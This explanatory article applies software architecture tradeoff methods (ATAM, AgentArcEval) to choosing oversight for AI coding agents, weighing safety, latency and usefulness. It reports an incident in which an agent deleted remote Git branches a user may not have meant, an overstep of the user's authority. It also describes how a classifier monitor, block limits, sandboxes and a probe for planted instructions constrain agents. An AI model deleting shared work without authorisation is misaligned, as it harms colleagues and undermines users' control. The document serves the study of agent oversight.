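# Analysing tradeoffs between safety oversight, latency and usefulness in AI agent systems

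## Agent systems, oversight and architecture evaluation

An agent system is a language model together with the tools, memory, permissions and checks that let it act for a user, for example by editing files, running commands or sending messages. Whoever deploys it has to decide how closely to watch what it does. Oversight means any check, by a person or a program, that can stop, delay, change or record one of the agent's actions. Architecture evaluation is the software engineering practice of examining a system's design against the qualities its users and owners want, ideally before anyone builds it. Teams can use it to decide which agent actions to check, how long a check may take and how much useful work it may block, since they can easily settle these questions by default.

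Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident, adapted from the company's internal incident log, that shows why these questions are hard. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work in Git, a version-control system. Local branches are on a programmer's own machine, while remote branches are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches.

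If nothing checks that command, the deletion happens immediately, and a colleague may lose work that exists nowhere else. If the agent has to ask first, the user can catch the mistake, but only if they are at the keyboard and read the prompt, and the task waits until they do. If a program blocks the command outright, the branches survive, but a user who did mean to delete the remote ones has to do it by hand. The command is identical in the harmful and harmless cases. They differ only in what the user meant, which four words don't make clear.

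### The parts of an agent system

The model at the centre of an agent only produces output such as text. Components outside the model turn that output into actions, such as deleting a code branch. *AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists these components. Short-term memory holds the configuration, recent events and the working context, up to the limit of what the model can read at once. Long-term memory keeps the history of earlier tasks and the knowledge the agent has built up. A planning component breaks the user's goal into steps and may revise the plan after criticism from the model itself, another model or a person. A selector picks a tool or another agent for each step, an execution engine carries out the steps, and a task monitor tracks their progress. Guardrails, which are built-in controls on an agent's behaviour, can attach to nearly any of these parts.

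In the branch case, the user's request enters the working context, and the model plans to list the branches and then carry out the deletion. For each step, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command. The execution engine then runs the command with whatever credentials it holds. A Git server checks credentials but not intent, so an agent using the user's account can delete branches if the user can. The output goes back into the context, and the model chooses its next step.

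In April 2026, Anthropic's writing on trustworthy agents used a coarser division into four layers: the model, the harness (the software that runs the model and passes on its requests), the tools and the environment. An attacker can exploit a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment even when the model is well trained. A permissive tool and a vague sentence were enough to cause the branch deletion without an attacker.

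### Where oversight can sit

The simplest check is for the agent to ask for approval before it acts, as Claude Code does by default before it runs commands or modifies files. But this produces many prompts. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of them and over time stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. The high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the actions may well be harmless. But someone who has just approved forty harmless commands can easily miss that the next one deletes something.

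A program can take the person's place. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier, itself a language model, checks an action against a set of rules and the user's own messages before the action runs. Many actions skip this check. File reads and searches skip it because they can't change anything, and edits inside the project folder skip it because the user can review them later in version control. Shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the folder go to the classifier. It would block the branch deletion, because its instructions treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and calls in the user. A separate probe scans what the agent reads, such as web pages and command output,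 and attaches a warning to anything that looks like a planted instruction.

Other oversight limits what the agent can do, whichever command it picks. A sandbox isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the machine and the network. Permissions can also be restricted, so that the agent's account can read the shared server but can't delete from it. The branch case then cannot happen, and the restriction needs no prompt and adds almost no wait. In another engineering post, Anthropic describes the aim as capping the "blast radius", the most damage an agent could do, and treats human supervision as one of two broad ways to do this.

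These limits also block actions the user wants. For example, an account without permission to delete remote branches can't delete one even when the user wants it gone. Sandboxes also need upkeep, because each new capability needs its own configuration and anything that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Official guidance tends to combine limits with human approval. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a January 2026 announcement from the country's digital ministry, advises organisations to limit agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data, and to define checkpoints where a human must approve.

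Logs, review and undo come after the action, so they need not add any waiting time, but they only allow repair if somebody can still reverse the action. A user can see a bad edit to a source file and revert it. A deleted remote branch is harder to recover. The user can find the command that removed it in a log, but restoring the branch depends on somebody still having a copy, and Anthropic classes the deletion as irreversible. Demand for this kind of oversight is likely to rise as agents run longer unattended. In a study of how people use agents, Anthropic found that the longest Claude Code sessions had grown from under 25 minutes of autonomous work to over 45 within three months, and concluded that effective oversight would require new infrastructure for monitoring agents after deployment.

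Checks at these positions can substitute for one another. Auto mode lets project edits skip the check beforehand because the check afterwards is good enough. Whether this tradeoff makes sense depends on the action and on what the team cares about most.

### Safety, latency and usefulness as quality attributes

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes the balance between autonomy and human oversight as a central tension in agent design. That seems right, but it doesn't much help someone choose a configuration. Software engineering has a more exact vocabulary based on quality attributes, which are measurable properties of a system beyond its functions, such as safety, performance or availability.

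Barbacci, Klein and colleagues (1995), in *Quality Attributes*, define safety as the property that lets people justifiably rely on the absence of accidents. They separate it from dependability, which concerns whether the system delivers its service. Avionics that keep working in bad conditions but direct the aircraft into a collision are dependable but unsafe, while a railway signalling system that always fails by stopping is safe but undependable. Similarly, an agent whose checks block every command may be safe, but it doesn't deliver its service.

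ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), the international standard for software quality, only recently added safety as a separate characteristic, which includes fail-safe behaviour and hazard warning. arc42, a reference site on software quality, defines safety in terms of danger to human life, health, property or the environment. A colleague's lost work barely counts as property under this definition. For an agent, the practical measure of safety is how rarely it carries out harmful actions that the user never authorised.

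Latency is the time a user or task waits, including the time that checks add. Barbacci and colleagues treat it as a window with a deadline, and warn against equating performance with speed, since a system with a good average can still miss an important deadline. The warning is especially relevant to approval prompts, because an automatic check usually adds a short delay, whereas a prompt may take two seconds or, if the user is away, an hour.

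An agent is more useful the more it completes of the work users want done and the less of their attention it needs. No standard attribute matches this definition exactly. The nearest in ISO/IEC's model is functional suitability, a product's capability to provide functions that meet its users' needs. One part of functional suitability already counts unnecessary steps against a product, so an agent that finished the job but asked for nine unnecessary approvals would score badly on that part.

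Barbacci and colleagues quote Boehm, who concluded in 1978 that calculating a single score for software quality might not be worth the effort, mainly because the quality characteristics conflict and users find it hard to quantify their preferences among them.

### Why structure decides so much, and early

Kazman, Klein and colleagues (1998), in *The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method*, start from the claim that in large systems qualities like performance and availability depend more on the architecture, the arrangement of the parts, than on the choice of language, algorithms or tests. Their worked example is a system that reports the temperatures of 16 furnaces to remote operators. With one server, 24 hardware failures a year and 12 hours for each repair, the system is down for about 279 hours a year. Adding a backup server cuts that to about 18. A cheaper design keeps the single server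 and gives each operator's machine a program that extrapolates the temperatures during an outage. This only reduces downtime to about 277 hours, and no realistic improvement to the extrapolation would bring it close to the two-server design.

The second server also halves the average delay, but it gives an attacker more chances to impersonate a server, so security gets worse as the other qualities improve. Kazman and colleagues say nobody should believe the exact figures, because they rest on assumed failure and attack rates. They do trust the large differences between designs, which are enough to choose a design.

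Agent systems have similar ceilings. If every shell command runs unchecked with the user's full credentials, a more careful instruction to the model may make a wrong deletion less likely, but nothing will stop one. Checking commands before they run, or using an account without deletion rights, adds a safeguard that applies to every command. Architecture determines less here than it does for the furnaces, because much of an agent's behaviour comes from its model, and a better model might have asked which branches the user meant. However, architecture still largely determines what happens when the model makes a mistake.

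Such decisions are also hard to reverse. Kazman, Klein and Clements (2000), in *ATAM*, call them the most far-reaching in their consequences and the most difficult to change once the system exists, and Lu and colleagues describe adapting an agent's architecture after deployment as expensive. Both are judgements from practice, but auto mode illustrates the problem. Under manual approval, many users had set up blanket permissions for convenience, such as a rule that let the agent run any shell command. Those rules would have let the most dangerous commands bypass the new classifier, so the software now drops those rules when a user enters auto mode. Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules will inevitably be incomplete. If the check had been there from the start, it would not have had to accommodate habits that users formed without it.

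### From SAAM to ATAM

The methods for examining such decisions in advance took shape at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University under contract to the US Department of Defense. *SAAM* (Kazman, Bass and colleagues, 1994) introduced the Software Architecture Analysis Method to test developers' claims about their own designs, such as that others could reconfigure the components with minimal effort. Teams used different words for the parts of their designs, which made comparison difficult, so analysts redescribed the designs in a common notation and then assessed how well each one supported a few concrete tasks. The paper compared three systems for building user interfaces on modifiability alone, using two sample changes. *Scenario-Based Analysis of Software Architecture*, by Kazman, Abowd and colleagues, followed with case studies, and by 1998 analysts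 had applied the method in fields including air traffic control, telephony and financial management.

Specialists in performance, availability and security had their own methods but typically worked in isolation. Kazman and colleagues wrote in 1998 that architects therefore made tradeoffs between these qualities "in the dark", unable to see how changing one would affect the others. They proposed the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), in which analysts study each attribute separately and then look for tradeoff points, elements such as the number of furnace servers that improve one attribute while worsening another. The 1998 version was a cycle of modelling and redesign. By 2000 it had become a structured review in nine steps, in which stakeholders test a design against ranked scenarios, short concrete cases of something happening to the system. Kazman and colleagues present the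 later version as a way to find risks early and say it is not meant to make precise predictions.

### Whether the method carries over to agents

ATAM needs an architecture that can be described in advance, which is difficult with agents. Lu and colleagues, including Rick Kazman, lead author of both ATAM reports, give several reasons. An agent takes a high-level goal and works out the subtasks, and to some extent its own structure, while it runs. It makes some tradeoffs itself, such as between cost and convenience, within limits the designer sets. It also keeps changing after deployment, so an assessment may go out of date within months. After reviewing 119 earlier studies, they concluded that existing methods need to be adapted for agents.

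Unforeseen agent actions may weaken scenario-based evaluation less than it seems. The agent decided on the spot to delete remote branches by pattern match, so the designer need not have foreseen that action. The designer had to decide whether a shell command could run unchecked, and with whose credentials. Lu and colleagues similarly conclude, in general terms, that guardrails become the main point of architectural control. Their method keeps ATAM's scenarios and its reliance on stakeholders.

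Even if an evaluation gets a team to write down how many harmful actions it will let through in exchange for faster responses, that doesn't by itself make the agent safer. In the 1998 procedure, a team whose design falls short may improve the design, refine the analysis or change some of the requirements, including those for safety. A written figure might make it harder for a manager to weaken a check quietly, or it might just give the manager something to bargain with. So even if a method built for conventional software can make these choices explicit for agents, explicit choices may not protect safety any better than tacit ones.

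## How an architecture tradeoff analysis is run

An ATAM evaluation takes about three days of meetings, with a break of several weeks after the first. On the first day, one to three evaluators meet the system's architect and one or two other people, such as the project manager, and go through the first six of the method's nine steps. During the break, the architect supplies any information that was missing on the first day. A larger group of stakeholders, including users, testers and maintainers, joins for the last two days, reviews the first six steps and completes the other three.

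*A Case Study in Applying the ATAM*, a book chapter about an evaluation for NASA in 2000, adds a preparation phase before these meetings and a follow-up phase after them. During preparation, the evaluators check that the design is complete enough to evaluate, agree a contract and assign roles. A full team has four to six members. One leads the discussion, one writes the scenarios where everybody can see them, one keeps the full record, and questioners each cover particular qualities, such as performance. Team members should not normally belong to the project under review. The NASA system processes data from Earth-observing satellites and contains about 1.2 million lines of custom code. Evaluating it took 128 person-hours of the evaluators' time and 154 of the project's.

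The times below come from the sample agenda that Kazman and colleagues published in 2000. The times for steps 1 to 6 cover only the first day.

| Step | Takes in | Produces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Present the method | Standard slides | Agreed expectations | 90 min |
| 2. Present the business drivers | Goals and constraints | Short list of goals and the qualities they need | 45 min |
| 3. Present the architecture | Design documents | Overview of the design | 60 min |
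| 4. Identify approaches | The architect's presentation | List of the main design approaches | 30 min |
| 5. Build the utility tree | Goals and qualities | Ranked scenarios | 60 min |
| 6. Analyse the approaches | Top-ranked scenarios | Risks, non-risks, sensitivity points and tradeoff points | 2 hours |
| 7. Brainstorm scenarios and vote | Stakeholders' concerns | A second ranked list | 90 min |
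| 8. Analyse the approaches again | Scenarios with the most votes | Additions to the findings of step 6 | 2.5 hours |
| 9. Present the results | Everything recorded so far | Findings, linked to the goals | 30 min |

### From goals to a utility tree

The presentation in step 1 is mostly meant to prevent false expectations. After one evaluation with SAAM, ATAM's predecessor, a stakeholder complained that nobody had checked whether the component interfaces were adequately defined. SAAM did not include such a check, but the leader hadn't made that clear.

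In step 2 the project manager presents the business goals, and the evaluators reduce them to five to ten, each with the quality attribute it depends on. Managers often reuse slides they made for a sponsor, so the evaluators have to find the goals themselves, which takes time that isn't scheduled.

The architect's presentation in step 3 can cause more serious trouble. It should show the system's parts, how they communicate and which hardware they run on, and trace a few important scenarios through them. For a US Army battlefield system, the contractor initially supplied two pages of diagrams that didn't correspond to the software in any rigorous way. Kazman and colleagues say this is typical and is the greatest single obstacle to a productive evaluation. The evaluators asked the contractor specific questions, such as which processes ran on which machines, and the answers gave them something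 they could analyse. If a system is already in use, even a clear description may be out of date, so the evaluators have to check it against the running system.

Step 4 produces a plain list of the main approaches in the design. NASA's system, for instance, had a client-server design, which suggested looking for clients competing for the same database. Architects who have never thought of their design as a set of approaches can find this step confusing, and the evaluators may have to compile the list from what they heard in step 3.

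The group then builds a utility tree, a ranked breakdown of quality attributes into concrete scenarios. The root is "utility", the overall goodness of the system, and it branches into broad attributes, then more specific concerns, then scenarios. One branch of NASA's tree started at performance, narrowed to a fivefold improvement in search times, and ended with a scenario in which a search for Landsat satellite data returns 100 hits in 30 seconds or less under normal operations. The 30-second limit is the response measure, which is used to judge whether the response is good enough. A requirement such as "The architecture shall be modifiable and robust" has no response measure, so no analysis could show that a design fails it. Scenarios with this defect are easy to recognise in a meeting because everyone agrees with them but nobody can say how a design could fail them.

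Each scenario gets two grades, one for its importance to the system's success and one for how hard the architects expect it to be to achieve. Kazman and colleagues use high, medium and low because they found that stakeholders can't reliably make finer distinctions. Scenarios that are both important and difficult are the obvious ones to analyse first. The NASA team instead used 10, 20 and 30, and added the two grades together. Keeping the grades separate is clearer, because a vital scenario that is easy to achieve and a trivial one that is very hard both add up to 40. People are often tempted to grade everything high on both scales, which makes the ranking no help in deciding where to spend the time. To counter this, the NASA evaluators have the designers vote on difficulty and the whole project team vote on importance.

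### Analysing a scenario and classifying what turns up

In step 6 the architect walks through each high-ranking scenario, and the evaluators ask which design decisions affect the response. For the Landsat search, NASA's architect estimated how much time each of seven decisions would add. The estimates totalled more than 400 seconds, against the target of 30. They were enough, without a sophisticated model, to show that the design would miss the target and where most of the time went.

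The evaluators sort the decisions they find into a few categories:

- A **sensitivity point** is a design decision on which one quality attribute strongly depends. The number of bits in an encryption key may be a sensitivity point for confidentiality.
- A **tradeoff point** is a design decision that affects two or more quality attributes, improving one while worsening another. Key length becomes a tradeoff point if longer keys also delay messages that have a strict deadline.
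- A **risk** is a decision that may prevent the system from meeting a requirement, or an important decision that nobody has made yet. A 32-bit key may be a risk.
- A **non-risk** is a decision that looks sound under stated assumptions. If messages arrive once a second and each takes under 30 milliseconds to process, a one-second deadline may be a non-risk. If messages start arriving faster, the team has to look again.

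To tell sensitivity points from tradeoff points, suppose the team changes one decision and nothing else. The decision is a sensitivity point if a single response measure changes a lot, and a tradeoff point if one measure improves while another gets worse. For example, requiring a user's approval before an agent runs a shell command is likely to be a tradeoff point, because it affects both safety and latency. Whether a decision is a risk depends on whether its present setting meets the requirements, so a tradeoff point can be a non-risk if the current compromise meets them all. Kazman and colleagues want the team to classify every sensitivity and tradeoff point as a risk or a non-risk by the end of the evaluation.

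The method's definitions of a tradeoff point are a little loose. One includes any decision that strongly affects two attributes, even if it improves both. Another requires that the attributes respond differently. The stricter definition is more useful, because a team has nothing to trade when both attributes improve.

A risk theme is a pattern that runs through several risks and threatens a business goal. For example, NASA's system kept only one copy of its main databases online. When the evaluators looked at upgrades, they found that this made any change to the databases slow to test and hard to reverse. They also found that backups required all database activity to stop for a consistency check. They grouped these findings under one theme, that the single copy compromised performance and availability, and linked it to the goal of taking in, processing and distributing large volumes of data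 at the same time.

The analysis can also stall for reasons that have little to do with the design. At another evaluation, the discussion of one scenario dragged on and the participants grew frustrated. The evaluators realised that the scenario was really two, and that people had been switching between them without noticing. They had also let the participants talk in their native language, which the evaluators couldn't follow. The discussion went smoothly once the evaluators had refined the scenario and moved the conversation back into English.

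### Why a wider group brainstorms afterwards

The utility tree comes first because the evaluators have limited time and need to know what to focus on. Two or three project members can work down from the business goals and agree on priorities fairly quickly. But a tree made this way mainly shows what the architect and project leader think matters, so it may omit the same things they overlooked when they designed the system.

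In step 7, all the stakeholders take turns around the room proposing scenarios from their own experience. They aim for about 30 to 60, covering ordinary use, expected growth and extreme cases such as half the servers failing at once. Once near-duplicates are merged, each person gets votes equal to 30% of the number of scenarios and can spread them out or put them all on one. In the Army evaluation, 40 scenarios gave each stakeholder 12 votes. The NASA evaluators had people cast half their votes going one way around the room and half going the other, so that whoever voted last couldn't decide the result.

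The evaluators then compare the winning scenarios with the tree. A scenario may already be in the tree, or it may fit under an existing branch as a new case. If it needs a new branch, the evaluators record a possible risk that the architect never considered the quality that branch represents. Where the two lists rank the same scenario differently, the group has to find out why. The architects and stakeholders may have used different criteria, or the architects may have designed for priorities that the stakeholders don't share.

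This check depends on who attends. If the client leaves out the operators, for example, nobody may raise their problems, and the two lists will agree because both omit them. The wider group also sees the tree before it brainstorms, which may steer it towards the architect's concerns, even though the leader tells people not to feel constrained by it. Votes measure how many people care about a scenario, so a rare but dangerous failure can get fewer votes than a common annoyance. The NASA evaluators let anyone argue for a scenario that lost the vote, but this only helps if someone recognises the danger.

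Step 8 repeats the analysis with the new scenarios. Ideally it turns up little, but if it reveals approaches the team had missed, the team goes back to step 4. At NASA, one brainstormed scenario asked an operator to report on a particular run of a scientific algorithm within two hours. The architect's walkthrough showed that the operator would have to query several databases and search the logs by hand, because no part of the system tracked requests from end to end. The evaluators recorded five new risks from this scenario.

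In step 9, the evaluators take a break of about 45 minutes to assemble their findings, then present them. At NASA the presentation lasted an hour, twice what the sample agenda allows. The findings rarely surprise anyone, because the scribe has been writing them on the wall throughout. The NASA evaluators thought it important to connect each risk theme with a business goal, since clients may have forgotten by then why the goals mattered. A manager can easily ignore a long list of technical risks that lacks this connection. A written report follows, ideally within ten working days.

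### The furnace system worked through

The furnace system shows how separate analyses of performance, availability and security lead to a tradeoff point. Two of the requirements in Kazman and colleagues' 1998 report matter most here. When an operator requests a temperature every ten seconds, the delay before a reading arrives may vary by no more than 20 seconds. The system may be down for no more than 60 minutes a year.

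Measuring a temperature and sending it over the network takes 1.36 seconds. If all 16 operators' readings queue at a single server, the last one takes 16 times as long, or 21.76 seconds. The delay can therefore vary by 20.4 seconds, which is just over the limit. With two servers, each queue holds eight readings and the variation falls to 9.52 seconds. The narrow miss also raised the question of how much a late reading would matter. If nobody is in danger and another reading arrives ten seconds later, relaxing the requirement may make more sense than buying a server.

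Availability depends on the kind of failure. If each of the 24 failures a year needs only a ten-minute restart, the single server is down for about four hours a year and the pair for 13 seconds. If each needs a 12-hour repair, even the pair misses the limit by a wide margin. It would also run on one server for more than 22 days a year, which lengthens delays.

Kazman and colleagues analysed security last, assuming that an attacker had 60 minutes before anyone noticed. An attacker who broke the connection and then posed as the server could expect about two successes in that time. Encryption reduced the expected number to 0.18. The program that extrapolates temperatures on each operator's machine had barely improved availability, but they found that it could also flag readings that differed too much from its predictions. If this let operators respond to an attack within five minutes, the expected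 number of successes fell to 0.17, about as good as encryption and at a much lower cost. They would have had little reason to keep the program if they had judged it on availability alone.

The tradeoff point is the number of servers. A second server presumably raises the cost, and it also weakens security. Operators' machines need extra logic to switch between servers, and an attacker can exploit that logic. More servers also mean more failures, and each failure gives an attacker a chance to impersonate the server that failed.

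The numbers are better evidence for the direction of the security effect than for its size. Waiting for a server to fail gave the attacker only 0.0072 expected successes in an hour. Doubling that would hardly matter next to the two successes from broken connections, and Kazman and colleagues did not quantify the danger from the switching logic. A team choosing between one server and two would want that figure first. Kazman and colleagues intend the results to be used in roughly this way, as a guide to what to investigate next.

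### Two military systems

The Army's battlefield system was meant to let battalions direct troops in real time. One machine, the Commander, acted as a server for up to 25 Soldier machines. They all shared a radio link that carried 9,600 bits a second, and only one machine could transmit at a time. One of the Soldier machines was a backup for the Commander, but the design provided no other backup if it had to take over, so an enemy could disable the whole system by destroying those two machines.

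Kazman and colleagues calculated how long a Soldier machine would need to gather the information for a takeover. It would have to download 280 kilobits of mission plans and 66 kilobits of environmental data, then collect 72 kilobits from each of the 24 other Soldiers. At 9.6 kilobits a second, this would take 216 seconds, during which no other machine could use the link. The requirements set no limit on this time, so the evaluators applied the 300-second limit for starting the system.

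They concluded that increasing the number of Soldiers to 35 would add about 90 seconds and exceed the limit. But their figures give 7.5 seconds per Soldier, so ten more Soldiers should add 75 seconds, for a total of 291 seconds, which is just within the limit. The error barely affects the main finding, because on either figure the time grows with every Soldier and a moderate expansion uses up nearly all the margin. They also found that the speed of the radio link affected performance more than any other factor they tried.

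The tradeoff point was the number of backups and how closely each one kept up with the Commander. More backups would let the system survive more failures, but keeping each one up to date would take about 1% of the link's capacity, plus the traffic for acknowledgements and repeated messages. The evaluators also noticed that the Commander and its backup exchanged far more data than any other machines. An enemy could identify both from the traffic pattern, without decrypting anything, and target them, but having several backups would hide the pattern.

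At the first meeting, the contractor offered no scenarios about performance or availability and worried mainly about changes to message formats. The requirements had been public for more than two years and didn't mention availability. By the end of the evaluation, the stakeholders regarded this omission as a major oversight. Asking a wider group is supposed to expose such gaps, though this one was found largely through the evaluators' questions and simple models.

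Jones and Lattanze (2001), in *Using the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method to Evaluate a Wargame Simulation System*, describe a two-day evaluation of Wargame 2000, a missile-defence simulator already well into development. The stakeholders proposed 31 scenarios, merged them into 29 and chose eight. Their top choice was a graphical tool for editing parameter files, the text files that define simulated objects such as radars. These files let the simulator start quickly, but staff had to make some changes by hand in several places, which slowed preparation for the next exercise. This delay mattered more because the organisation expected to go from one exercise a year to one a month. The project had repeatedly postponed the tool, but during the evaluation all the stakeholders came to see it as a priority.

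Wargame 2000 was also required not to fail during a game, but this requirement had no usable response measure. To meet it, the developers had added monitors that kept checking whether each component was still running. The monitors used network capacity, which slowed the simulation. Without a number for acceptable failures, nobody could say how much monitoring was enough. Jones and Lattanze list this as a sensitivity point, although it also qualifies as a tradeoff point because monitors improve reliability and worsen performance. The label matters less than the fact that some of the people present had not realised that asking for more reliability would slow the simulation.

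### What the method leaves open

Kazman and colleagues call any architecture evaluation a "garbage-in-garbage-out process". They consider ATAM successful if it identifies trends, for example that more backups will slow the radio link. An early design doesn't contain enough information for precise predictions, and the meetings usually leave time only for rough calculations. When a trend looks serious, the team is supposed to follow up with a prototype or a more detailed model.

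Coverage is also limited, because evaluators typically analyse only ten to fifteen scenarios in total, and a decision that no scenario touches may go unexamined. Clients usually stop analysing scenarios when the evaluators leave. At NASA, the project's own staff analysed another twenty without help, which the evaluators called extraordinary.

The method also doesn't choose a design. Recommendations are optional, and although later extensions compare costs and benefits, the 2000 version ends with a list of risks. In the Army case, the evaluators gave the contractor three ways to add backups, but someone still had to model how each would affect the radio link. Kazman and colleagues don't report which one the contractor picked, and treat the choice as relatively unimportant for their purposes.

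## Writing and ranking scenarios for an agent system

NASA's architect could list in advance the seven design decisions that would affect the response time of the Landsat search. Nobody can make such a list for an agent's next task, because the agent works out the steps while it runs, but the team can still write down the request and the outcome it wants.

In response, Lu and colleagues propose changing the scenarios to test how well the agent breaks a goal into subtasks, including how it resolves an ambiguous request, and how much of the process people can observe. Where the agent makes tradeoffs itself, the architect designs the limits, such as a cap on computing costs or a fallback for when something goes wrong. A team can test whether an agent ever exceeds its budget without predicting how it will spend the money.

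Changes after release are harder to handle because an agent may retrain on feedback, rearrange its workflows or switch tools. Lu and colleagues conclude that teams have to keep monitoring the agent in use and repeat the evaluation periodically.

### AgentArcEval's inputs and steps

AgentArcEval, a method published in October 2025, extends ATAM with more inputs and a second cycle that continues after deployment. As in ATAM, the evaluators need a description of the project and its architecture, and the stakeholders' views on goals and priorities. They also need the applicable regulations and policies, a catalogue of ready-made agent scenarios, and operating data if the agent is already in use. Either the project's own architects or outside experts can run the evaluation.

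The evaluators first clarify the agent's goals and review the rules it has to comply with. They use these to derive requirements for its qualities and guardrails, and they go through the architecture with the project team. At design time they write "context scenarios", concrete cases for this agent, and rank them by importance, potential impact and risk, and relevance to the agent's goals. They then analyse the architecture against the scenarios and recommend improvements, a step that is optional in ATAM.

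The team monitors the agent for new risks at run time. As the agent changes, the team revises and reranks the scenarios and repeats the analysis. Lu and colleagues don't say how large a change should trigger this, so a team needs its own rule, such as repeating the analysis whenever it adopts a new model or changes a default permission.

AgentArcEval's published steps omit ATAM's second round, in which a wider group proposes scenarios and votes on them. Stakeholders contribute throughout, but nobody has to compare the architects' list with one drawn up independently by others. A team could easily restore this round and probably should.

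Lu and colleagues collected situations for the catalogue from three deployed agent projects and earlier research, then kept one for each of eleven attributes: accuracy, adaptability, efficiency, privacy, security, fairness, availability, observability, transparency, safety and contestability (people's ability to challenge the agent's decisions). Each situation had to have occurred in a real deployment and fit the standard six-part format, so that somebody could verify the outcome. The six parts are the source of an event, the stimulus (the event itself), the environment, the affected part of the system, the response and the response measure.

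The safety and efficiency entries bear most directly on oversight:

| Part | Safety | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A user, external system or internal monitor that detects potentially unsafe behaviour | A user, or the agent itself, with a need for a quick response based on earlier interactions |
| Stimulus | An event that can cause unintended or harmful behaviour | A request that the agent can answer faster by using relevant memory |
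| Environment | Safety is critical | Responsiveness is important |
| Affected part | The prompt optimiser, which refines the request for the model, and workflow execution | The agent's memory, the retriever, which finds stored material, and the generator, which writes the answer |
| Response | The agent detects the threat and immediately triggers safety mechanisms: it refuses unsafe goals, halts unsafe operations, switches to a safe fallback mode, isolates faulty components, alerts people or activates guardrails | The agent responds quickly by using previous results, existing workflows or past experience |
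| Response measure | Rate of threat detection, percentage of unsafe events avoided, percentage of events that need human intervention, time to mitigate a threat | Response time, cost |

These scenarios are templates, so their measures have no values yet. They also lack a clear measure of oversight's downsides. An agent that refused every request would avoid 100% of unsafe events, and the safety scenario doesn't measure how many harmless actions the agent blocked. The efficiency scenario is about reusing stored answers, so it might not capture the delay from a slow check on a shell command. The percentage of events that need human intervention comes closest to measuring the demand on users' attention, but it isn't clear whether a higher or lower percentage is better. A high percentage could mean that the agent asks when it should, or that it needs constant supervision.

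Failures are easier to diagnose when each scenario names the part of the agent it affects. Souza and Machado (2026), in *Toward Architecture-Aware Evaluation Metrics for LLM Agents*, argue that existing evaluations concentrate on the model and overlook how planners, memory and tool routers shape an agent's behaviour, which makes failures hard to diagnose. If an agent deletes the wrong branch, an overall score records only the failure, while a scenario for the component that checks commands shows the team where to look.

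### The Luna tax copilot

Lu and colleagues tried the method on Luna, an assistant that gives Australian tax professionals recommendations with references to the tax office's legal database. The analysts chose seven of the eleven attributes as directly relevant to Luna's risks and priorities. They wrote one scenario for each, and the project team confirmed the scenarios and their priorities.

| Attribute | Priority | Response measure |
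|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | High | At least 95% accuracy in giving relevant responses, and 95% correct references |
| Transparency | High | At least 95% of users understand the explanation, and at least 95% of references are correct |
| Contestability | High | Experts review and resolve every contested case within 48 hours |
| Privacy | High | Luna filters 99% of sensitive data |
| Adaptability | Medium | 99% of valid feedback leads to a correct update |
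| Efficiency | Medium | Under 1 second for queries that Luna has answered before |
| Observability | Medium | Luna logs all queries, responses and feedback |

The scenarios showed that Luna's existing design had nothing to support adaptability, efficiency or observability. The team added a memory for feedback and earlier answers, a step that looks for a similar past query, and a layer that logs every component's inputs and outputs. Before Luna reuses an answer, it must also check that the answer still agrees with current law.

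Several other decisions involved tradeoffs. The team added a reranker, which uses a language model to reorder the legal sources that a search finds. They expected it to improve accuracy significantly, though it might increase latency and cost. They considered generating several prompts for each query to understand it better, but decided against it because the extra model calls would cost too much. They also chose to collect new tax rulings weekly instead of daily to save money. The new design has guardrails on all components, whereas the old one removed private information only from the user's prompt.

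These decisions look sensible, but the response measures did little to determine them. The only latency measure covers queries that Luna has answered before. New queries have no time limit, so the delay that the reranker adds to them couldn't count against it. Guardrails on every component and the check against current law could slow repeated queries too, using up part of the one second allowed, but Lu and colleagues didn't analyse either delay.

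The analysts also left out safety, security, fairness and availability. Because Luna advises professionals, much of the harm it could do would come through wrong answers, and the accuracy scenario covers some of that. Leaving out security is harder to justify, because Luna handles personal and company data and its privacy scenario describes only ordinary use, without an attacker.

Lu and colleagues name no sensitivity points for Luna. The interval between collections of rulings could be one, since a new ruling may be up to a week old before Luna can use it, but someone would have to measure how much accuracy depends on the interval. Lu and colleagues report no measurements of Luna's accuracy, speed or privacy before or after the redesign, and the case ends before the run-time steps begin.

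Two of the nine authors work for Empathetic AI, the company that makes Luna, and the team developed the method partly from its experience with a tax copilot. The case is reasonable evidence that a team can use the procedure to find missing features, but weak evidence that the resulting agent is better or that an ordinary design review would have missed the same gaps.

### Turning a wish into three scenarios

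Suppose a manager wants a coding agent to be "safe but fast". To turn this into a requirement that a design could fail to meet, the team can ask what event people are worried about, what would trigger it, and whether the user would be present when it happened. After the branch incident, "safe" might mean that the agent doesn't delete colleagues' work by mistake, and "fast" might mean that checks don't delay routine tasks. The manager presumably also expects the agent to delete a branch when a user really wants it gone, although they didn't say so.

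The table lists these three expectations as scenarios. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through, and the false block rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops. The numbers are examples of targets a team might set.

| Part | Mistaken deletion | Routine work | Authorised deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The agent, acting on a vague request | A user who is waiting for the result | A user with a specific request |
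| Stimulus | The agent issues a command to delete remote branches that the user never mentioned | The agent issues 40 harmless shell commands in one task | The agent issues a command to delete three remote branches that the user listed by name |
| Environment | The user is away, and the agent has the user's credentials | Working hours, with normal load | The user is away, and the agent has the user's credentials |
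| Affected part | The check on shell commands | The check on shell commands | The check on shell commands |
| Response | The system stops the command before it runs, logs it and gives the agent the reason | The system checks and runs every command | The system deletes those three branches without asking again |
| Response measure | Miss rate of at most 1% | Checks add at most 1 second to 95% of commands and at most 45 seconds to the whole task | False block rate of at most 2% |

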